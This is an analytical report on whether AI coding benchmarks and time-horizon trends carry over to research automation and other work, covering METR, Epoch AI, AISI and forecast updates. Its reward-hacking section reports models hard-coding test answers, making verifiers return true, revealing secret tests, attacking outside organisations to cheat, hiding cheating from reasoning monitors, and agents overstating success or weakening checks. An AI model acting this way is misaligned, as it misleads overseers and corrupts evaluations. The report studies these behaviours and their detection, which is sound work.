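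OpenAI's records of its own work also suggest that AI still lacks some coding skill, not only judgment. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, since an agent can do some long tasks and still fail many shorter ones.

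Naam uses this kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. From benchmark scores, Naam extrapolates a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). But METR's longest measured horizon, 27 hours, is for 50% success, and 80% horizons in its 2025 paper were four to six times shorter. Dividing Naam's 26.7 hours by that factor gives about 4.5 to 6.7 hours, or 22 to 33 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also gets a ratio of 33 by comparing the same models.

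Even a ratio of 22 is large. Some of it may come from impossible or badly specified requests, which METR removes from its own tasks but companies can't remove from their staff's work. The low figure still matters to managers, because if an agent can't reliably do jobs that take a person more than 12 minutes, someone has to keep checking its work, which limits how much research time it can save.

### A forecast built on these numbers

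Forecasters use estimates of research speed to predict when AI might fully take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI 2027 scenario, revised its predictions five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call that assessment the biggest reason for the change.

Their main milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches it roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic forecaster about AI progress, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar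 work before 2028.

They first used METR's figures to estimate the speed-up due to AI alone, at 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same answer, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then used several methods to estimate the date of the milestone.

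| Method | Main input | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in labour uplift | Staff's own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in automation at Anthropic | Company data on how far AI has automated each research task | Late 2027 |
| Estimate the extra uplift from each point on a capability index | Benchmark index, with or without staff reports | July or December 2027 |
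| Run the group's full model, keeping only outcomes that match METR | The speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

None of these methods uses a coding benchmark on its own. Software scores enter mainly through the capability indexes, which combine them with other benchmarks, and through METR's estimate, which is partly based on such an index. These methods improve on forecasts that just extend a time-horizon chart, because their inputs are closer to research. But several of these inputs are now staff opinions or company figures, which are harder for outsiders to examine than a test.

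The dates in the table also agree more closely than independent estimates would, because most of the methods rely on evidence about recent progress at Anthropic. If METR's figure is wrong, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. METR found an acceleration of 1.4 instead of about 2 when it included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, a doubling implies a speed-up due to AI of less than 1.4.

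The full model is sensitive to earlier data too. Its predictions moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from May to November was slower than in most of the outcomes that matched only the November figure. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions.

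Davidson accepts that the evidence suggests full automation will come sooner, but is less confident about what would follow. For progress to keep accelerating, better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research despite limited computing power, and the extra research has to produce better models. Davidson thinks the evidence is much stronger than before for the first step, but only somewhat stronger for the other two. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could cope with that.

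### Measuring the automation directly

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and with what effects. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as generating ideas and choosing between them. A high score also doesn't show whether a company has changed how it works, since fitting a new tool into an organisation takes time.

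Several of the proposed measures would supply facts that the disputes above turn on.

| Measure | What it would add to a coding score |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | The share of research that is coding, and what takes up the rest |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | The actual effect on a piece of work, rather than what staff believe |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether more experiments, rather than more labour, explain faster progress |
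| Number of researchers, and the share of spending that goes on capital | Whether AI is replacing people or adding to their work |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much people still decide |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | How many of AI's mistakes people failed to catch |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | Whether automation is making the systems harder to control |

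Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. Measures of oversight are the furthest from what benchmarks test, because a model's coding score would be the same whether automation narrowed this gap or widened it. Automation could narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and people freed from routine work could spend more time checking. It could also widen the gap if agents produce code and experiments faster than anyone can review them, or if researchers stop working closely enough with the code to notice errors.

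Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how quickly AI speeds up safety research with how quickly it speeds up capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to automate because safety is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. If so, a company could truthfully report that AI had sped up its research while its safeguards fell further behind its models' capabilities.

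No single measure would be enough. The share of spending that goes on capital could rise because chips became more expensive, and the number of researchers could fall because a company ran short of money. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. For instance, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if reviews were also finding more defects in AI-generated work.

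OpenAI has begun to publish such data. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, covers how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run and how spending on agents compares with staff costs. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost more than $5 million over a working year, so a company's spending on agents could soon be a clearer sign of automation than its headcount.

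Companies are often least willing to share the most useful figures. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Chan and colleagues expected some reluctance and suggested that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments or outside auditors, while the public would see only industry-wide totals. Those totals would protect commercial secrets, but they would also hide whether one company was speeding up while the others were not.

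## What it means that developers train hardest on code

Most of the evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from tasks that a program can grade, and developers train their models hardest on these tasks. According to Premise 3 in the case for software tasks, this is an advantage, because so much effort has gone into code that results there should show how far current methods can reach. But it could also mean that code makes AI look better than it is. Which view is right depends on why training works so well on code and whether the reason applies to other work.

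### Training on a coding task, step by step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a task, a model that can attempt it and a program that can check the result. The task could again be to write a function that counts the days between two dates.

1. The training system gives the model the instructions and a copy of the task environment.
2. The model makes a number of separate attempts, say 16. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
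3. The grader runs the tests on every attempt. An attempt that passes them all earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.
4. The system compares each reward with the group's average. If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above it and a failing one 0.25 below.
5. The system adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the passing attempts become more likely and the failing ones less likely.
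6. The system repeats this with many other tasks.

In a simple version of the method, the change to the parameters is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and ∇ log p(attemptᵢ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The sum runs over all 16 attempts.

Nobody has to write a correct solution or explain what was wrong with a bad one, so a model can find methods that no programmer showed it. But each attempt, which may run to hundreds of lines, gets only one score. That score doesn't show which lines led to the reward, so training takes a huge number of attempts. If all 16 attempts at a task pass or all 16 fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a constant supply of tasks that their current model solves some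 of the time.

### Gradable tasks are trainable tasks

Training tasks, like benchmark tasks, need a reproducible environment, a clear goal, an accurate test and a cheap check. Cheap checks matter even more in training because developers need so many of them. Suppose a developer runs 16 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks. A computer that takes a few seconds per check can manage the resulting 1.6 million checks. The experts who graded GDPval needed more than an hour per comparison. At one hour each and the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, 1.6 million checks would cost about $54 million and take 800 people a year of full-time work.

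Both groups also look for tasks of similar difficulty. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, said METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, and acknowledged that this could bias the selection. Which tasks seem achievable in that time depends partly on what developers are training for.

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but developers can still build thousands of similar ones to train on. A model trained on those will probably do better on METR's tasks than on the ordinary work they are meant to represent. This is why Kwa argues that a gradable task will overstate models' ability unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, but the developers have far more money to spend on realism.

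A benchmark can be useful without meeting that demanding standard, since exaggerating ability to the same degree over time would not change the trend. But the exaggeration may have grown. Developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning around 2024, so scores may have risen further above real ability just when progress seemed to speed up.

### An early sign or an overestimate

In his AXRP interview, David Rein defends the focus on code with an argument that depends on the training methods being general. The argument can be laid out in three steps.

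1. Developers have concentrated on code, so code shows roughly the best that current methods can do.
2. The methods would also work in other fields.
3. Developers will apply them there, because customers will pay for the results.

Conclusion: what AI can do in code now is an early sign of what it will be able to do elsewhere.

Rein accepts that models are weak at work developers have neglected, but the rival view is that this weakness is more than temporary. Developers focused on code largely because it was easy to grade, and evaluators chose it for the same reason. The main benchmarks therefore cover the work on which training succeeds most easily, and they overstate AI's general ability for as long as other work remains hard to grade.

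The disagreement is mostly about the second step. The formula above contains nothing specific to programming, so in that sense the method is general, but the reward, r, has to come from outside it. Ordinary commercial spending should close the gap if other fields lag only because developers haven't got round to them, but it will help much less if they lag because nobody can check the work cheaply.

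Arithmetic is an example of a machine ability that did not spread to other work. In the 1940s, people were paid to multiply long numbers by hand, and machines soon did this far better. Anyone who took this as a sign that machines would soon do the rest of office work would have been wrong by decades, because the method calculators used was not general. Rein brought up calculators to make a different point, that the cost of human work is a poor guide to when machines will be able to do it.

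Language models support Rein's view much better. The same model writes code, drafts letters and analyses data. Some of what it learns from code, such as looking for the cause of an error before trying again, could help with other work. Developers can also use AI models as graders where no test exists. Checking then takes little effort, but a grader that is easy to fool will reward work that only looks good.

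### Which measures sped up

If reinforcement learning explains much of the recent progress, that progress should be fastest where developers have used it most. Epoch AI provided some evidence on this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026. It looked at four measures:

- its own capabilities index
- METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
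- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine learning code under tight restrictions

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, then checked how well the curve predicted the scores of models released over the following months. For the time horizon, it used the logarithm, so a straight line means the doubling time is constant and an upward bend means it has shortened.

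Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted the scores best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give an exact growth rate.

Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its whole history best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual conditions may explain this, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. However, the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

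WeirdML V2 is the exception even though it also consists of programming and is graded by a program, which measures how accurate the resulting models are. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, scores sped up on tests that resembled the training, and being easy to grade was not enough for WeirdML V2 to benefit in the same way. That would be a problem for Rein's argument, which needs the gains to spread much further than from one kind of programming to another. But WeirdML V2 is one benchmark with a short history, and developers could presumably train for its conditions.

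Progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. None of the four measures was designed to track work that is hard to check, so the analysis can't settle whether progress there sped up too. It also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because over the same few months developers gave models more computing power to use while answering, and models began to write out their reasoning.

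### Reward hacking

Errors in a test do more harm in training than on a benchmark. Suppose the tests for the date function use only ten pairs of dates. A model could store the ten answers in a table instead of counting days, and it would earn the same reward as a model that solved the problem. Step 5 would then make the model more likely to do this again. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an OpenAI model that planned during training to make a verification function return "true" every time.

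METR reported in June 2025 that it had seen increasingly clear examples of models trying to cheat on its tasks. Asking models not to cheat had little effect. According to Rogero, METR found reward hacking in 80% of runs both with the original instructions and when it added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70% when METR told the model that researchers would use its work to fight Alzheimer's disease, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. These rates are all multiples of five, which suggests a small number of runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

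A threat worked better in a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The task was to speed up a training script, and the rules forbade copying an existing reference model instead of training one. OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs, and clearer rules did not help. With a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three of ten runs. The author could not explain why the warning worked and thought the fix was probably brittle.

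There is some direct evidence that training encourages this behaviour. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on how o3 behaves when it believes that what a person wants differs from what the grader rewards. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training went on. The US standards agency NIST also links the problem to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning on complex tasks such as software development. It advises evaluators to think harder about loopholes, because models may have had the chance to learn to exploit them in training.

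By 2026, models were using more elaborate methods. In June, the coding company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at problems from SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Only the remaining 37% of successes are good evidence that the model could solve the problems itself, though it might have solved some of the others without help. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. For more than two months before that, models had been exploiting an internal OpenAI system while the company continued to train them.

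Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of text without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

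| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. AISI found no sign that more capable models cheated more often, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more. Of three other studies that Rogero compares, two found that more capable models generally cheated more, and the third found the opposite. Each of the first two had one developer's models as an exception. Evaluators therefore can't correct for cheating by assuming that it rises or falls steadily with capability.

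### Finding the cheating and rescoring the runs

According to METR's page of current time horizons, AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people at METR then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. A full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

AISI also combines an AI monitor with manual review. It refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating, but treats the cheating rates it finds as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. Asking the models was not a reliable substitute, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Rogero warns that penalising models for reasoning openly about cheating can teach them to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

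METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. In June 2026, that rule greatly affected the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

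| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take more than 16 months of progress to change the figure as much as the choice of scoring rule does.

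Each of the three ways to score runs in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. That judgement is sensible, but it relies partly on the trend that the measurement was supposed to test.

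METR also notes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so a rate measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another. The problem also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis by the research group Transluce of real coding sessions, which found that agents often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions included a severe case.

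Reward hacking is evidence that code scores overstate ability, but mainly when evaluators fail to catch it. A score corrected for cheating can still be an early sign of what AI will do in other fields. Cheating is also easier to correct for in code than it would be elsewhere, because a reviewer can read the commands an agent ran and see, for example, that it opened the answer file.

### How long other fields take to catch up

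To tell the two views apart, researchers need to know whether and how quickly fields with slow or costly grading catch up with code. A gap between code and other work at a single moment is compatible with both views, and even a growing gap can be misleading.

Suppose another field follows the same path as code, but L months later. If time horizons double every d months, the gap between the two fields is a factor of 2^(L/d). With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of seven months, the horizon in code is about 3.3 times as long. If progress in code then speeds up to one doubling every 3.6 months, the gap widens to a factor of ten over the next year. The delay is still 12 months, but the other field's horizon keeps doubling every seven months during that year because it hasn't yet reached the point where code sped up.

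| | When code speeds up | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other field speeds up after a year | 3.3 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| The other field never speeds up | 3.3 times | 10 times | 31 times |

In this example, nobody could distinguish the two cases during the first year, because the difference appears only when the other field speeds up or fails to. If the delay were three years, people would have to wait that long to find out. The claim that code is an early sign would then be of little practical use unless its supporters named a delay in advance, which Rein did not do.

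The acceleration that Epoch AI found began with the reasoning models of 2024, so any effect on other fields has had about two years to appear. There is little evidence from work that is hard to grade. METR's staff found none of the models' work useful on the evaluation-design task, which has no automatic test. Newsroom America nevertheless reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on it, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which is a fast improvement.

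Naam points to evidence in the other direction. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that agents could reliably complete in OpenAI's research grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. But four months is a short period, and staff may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. Much of that research is also programming, so the comparison is more between tidy and messy tasks than between code and other fields.

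A better test would separate developers' effort from the difficulty of grading. The two are hard to tell apart because developers have put most of their effort into fields that are easy to grade. If models improve quickly in easily graded fields that developers had neglected, once developers start to train on them, the obstacle was lack of effort, as Rein's argument assumes. Grading was the obstacle if models stay far behind, after several years of heavy spending, in fields that are hard to grade but valuable enough for developers to work on anyway.

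Researchers would also have to measure progress in the costly fields with human graders. If someone turned legal drafting into automatic tests, developers could train on similar tests, and scores would rise even if lawyers found the drafts no more useful. The graders would need to apply the same standard for years, and the tasks would need to stay hard enough to challenge new models. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

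## Whether results on code carry over to other work

Many people follow coding benchmarks hoping to learn how good AI is at other work. Three kinds of results might carry over: the level of ability at a given moment, such as a time horizon of ten hours; how fast that level rises as new models come out; and the ranking of models.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours in code and ten minutes in bookkeeping, and its successor reaches 16 hours in code and 20 minutes in bookkeeping. Growth and ranking carry over, because the successor doubled both horizons. The level does not, and someone who assumed it did would overestimate each model's bookkeeping horizon by a factor of 48. If the successor's bookkeeping horizon were only 11 minutes, only the ranking would carry over.

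Growth in capability, the ranking of models, and the level of performance may each carry over from code to other work, but evidence that one does is not evidence that the others do. Forecasters mostly need growth to carry over. A company choosing between two models needs the ranking to carry over, and a manager deciding whether to hand a job to a model needs the level to carry over.

### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

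METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compared the level and growth of AI time horizons across several fields. METR ran almost no new tests and mainly used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some way to estimate how long the tasks take a person.

METR's usual method needs a result for every task, but many leaderboards publish only one percentage per model. A single percentage can't determine both the time horizon and the slope of the curve. In those cases METR set the slope at 0.6, its average on software tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

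The estimated AI time horizon is much shorter on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on an ordinary computer, than on software tasks. Ho (2025) reports in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that people took a median of 112 seconds per OSWorld task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI system scored 42.5%. METR divides the human times by the human success rate, because a task that many people fail is harder than its length suggests, and this raises the 112 seconds to about 155. If every task were that long, a score of 42.5% would put the horizon half a doubling lower, at about 109 seconds. METR first estimated the software horizon of OpenAI's o3, from the same spring, at about an hour and a half, roughly 50 times as long.

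METR's own estimates were similar. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and code were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is equivalent to that gap if horizons double every four months, since six doublings multiply a horizon by 64.

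Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and found that the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. Over three years, that multiplies the horizon by 3.5, whereas doubling every four months multiplies it by 512. But METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead, so the figure may describe one product more than the whole field. Driving software is also separate from the language models in the other comparisons, so this result can't show how well one model's skills carry over.

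Many of the human times were rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on a few dozen mathematics problems and estimated times for programming puzzles from his own practice for job interviews. When METR applied the rough method to its own software tasks, the horizons came within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. Errors of that size could not produce a 40- to 100-fold gap, but METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

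The comparison is good evidence that the level of capability on code did not carry over to computer use in 2025. It is weaker evidence that growth carried over, because its only computer-use tests were OSWorld and WebArena, a similar benchmark of tasks on websites.

Ho estimates that a similar analysis based on chess would have given AI systems of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, although those systems could do almost nothing besides play chess. The estimate depends on a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time, but the point holds without an exact figure.

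Kwa predicted in the comments on Ho's essay that benchmarks closer to economic output would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement. The computer-use results in METR's comparison two months later fit Kwa's prediction, but the comparison included few tasks that anyone would pay for.

### Why a longer video is not a longer task

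A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, each doubling of task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. At the software slope of 0.6, each doubling raises the odds by a factor of about 1.8.

Video length is a poor basis for estimating a model's time horizon on video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. This would give a 2024 model a time horizon of more than 16 hours, which is not credible.

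A question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. Someone who wants to know the colour of a car in a film can skip to the right scene, which takes about as many steps in a two-hour film as in a ten-minute one. But debugging a program for two hours usually involves many more steps than debugging for ten minutes, and an early mistake can spoil later steps.

METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect of video length. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. Doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

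Such fields can still have useful scores. METR recommends reporting the percentage of correct answers instead of a time horizon, but that leaves no common unit for comparing video with code.

### What had changed by 2026

The best new evidence comes from cybersecurity. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's software results. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks had been eight months just three months earlier, so a half-month difference between the two fields means little.

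Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method to test models on offensive cybersecurity tasks, with the help of ten security professionals. The time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and stood at about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on software was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This suggests that the horizon is about four times as long on software, though Lyptus's limit of two million tokens per task may explain some of the gap.

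Later models made the gap harder to measure. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six AISI tasks rated at eight hours or more, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. The longest task lasts 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how long a task these models could handle. METR has the same problem above 16 hours.

In a harder test, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how models would do against real, defended systems.

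The level and growth of AI capability in cybersecurity are therefore fairly close to those in software. This only mildly supports generalising from code to other work, since hacking consists largely of reading and writing programs and METR's software tasks include some hacking.

Computer use has also improved. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that an agent called Sai scored 73% in August and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.57%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 42.5% of 2025 because they come from a new version of OSWorld. Calculating a time horizon from them would also require knowing how long people take to do the tasks. If the horizon of 109 seconds had doubled every four months since spring 2025, it would have reached about half an hour by August 2026. Timing people on the new tasks would show whether that happened and whether computer use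 is still two years behind.

Even a known gap would be hard to interpret. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty as task length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. If computer use has a similar flat stretch, an agent could move from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with little improvement in ability, and the 2025 gap would have looked larger than it was. But nobody has shown that other fields have such a stretch.

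*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the broadest evidence on office work. It collected more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 models on over 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the US economy. Experienced workers rated each response from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that a manager could use it without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time, but were better than an average worker only 27% of the time.

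| Job family | Usable without edits | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Computing has no special lead here. One likely reason is that the models could only write a reply of up to 700 words. They couldn't run a program, read the error message and try again, which is how coding agents get many of their results. Models' advantage in software may depend on that loop as much as on knowledge of code.

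Task length had little effect: the success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On METR's scale, that is a slope of about 0.08 per doubling, well below the 0.25 METR required to report a horizon. The curve for all 41 models falls to 50% only at about 100 hours. Taken literally, that would mean a typical model from 2024 or 2025 was far better at office work than the best models were at software. Reading it that way would repeat the mistake of giving Gemini a 16-hour horizon in video.

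Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length models could handle doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figures for software at the time. But they warn that the doubling time looks very short when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so they prefer to measure the success rate itself. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If it continued to rise by 8 to 10 points a year, it would reach around 80% by the end of 2026. This progress is rapid, but it can't be converted into a number of months by which other work lags behind code.

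The curve could also be flat because the ratings missed something. A 700-word reply may satisfy a reviewer without covering all the work a person would do in 20 hours. The researchers argue that errors in the reported times can't explain the difference from METR's results, because the times would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5. The Remote Labor Index, which required models to produce finished work, also showed no link between human time and success, so short replies may not be the reason the curve is flat.

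### One ability behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is a statistical reason to expect results on code to carry over to some extent. Statisticians call whatever the scores have in common a general factor. If this factor explains much of the variation in scores, a code score partly predicts results on other work.

Epoch AI uses this idea to combine several mathematics benchmarks into one index. Its formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

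chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each model has the same θ for every question.

Suppose the same formula covers code and law, a is 1 for every question, a coding question has a difficulty of 0, and a legal question has a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 1 would succeed 73% of the time on the coding question and 27% on the legal one. A model with an ability of 2 would succeed 88% of the time on the coding question and 50% on the legal one. Someone who knew only the coding results could work out each model's ability and use it to predict the legal results.

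A researcher who uses a general factor to predict whether a model can answer a legal question needs to know how difficult the question is, and can learn that only from models that have already tried it. The general factor therefore can't show how capable a model is in a field that nobody has tested.

As long as a is positive, the formula also gives the model with the higher θ a better chance on every question. It therefore can't represent one model being better at code and another at law, and any such difference in strengths becomes unexplained error. Sai's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 may be an example, since Sai's maker built it for computer use.

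The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are compared. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and each benchmark adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 10²/(10² + 3²), or about 0.92, and one score predicts 84% of the variation in the other. Among the leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The correlation would then fall to 3²/(3² + 3²), or 0.5, and one score would predict just 25% of the variation in the other. A code score is therefore a good guide to whether a model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at legal work, but a poor guide to which of this month's leading models will be best at it.

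Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence that models improve at many kinds of work together. Leading models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by a similar amount at every task length, and the gains were broadly similar across job families, with a few exceptions. Results in cybersecurity also hint at this. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on regulating AI that can hack, cites AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Models from two developers had scored almost the same on AISI's expert-level tasks, 71.4% and 68.6%.

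Scores on code and on legal work can rise together even if learning to code doesn't help a model with law. Newer models are trained on more data, with more computing power and more methods, which could raise their scores in every field. To test whether training on code improves legal work, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, give only one of them extra training on code, and compare their results on legal tasks.

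The general factor also doesn't explain some known results, such as the lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2, which also consists of programming tasks. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's general index still fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test. The index might have ranked the models correctly, but it didn't show how far the best ones were from meeting that standard.

### Work that has no benchmark

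METR's comparison covered only fields that already had benchmarks, which may have biased the results. Benchmark tasks are easy to train on, and METR adds that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. If so, a comparison of benchmarks would show fast growth in every field it covered, even if models were barely improving at most other work.

METR acknowledges that management and nursing, which it calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, need skills that are mostly missing from the benchmarks it compared. It had data on few fields with short time horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate. This matters for forecasts because AI can't do a whole job until it acquires the last skill the job needs.

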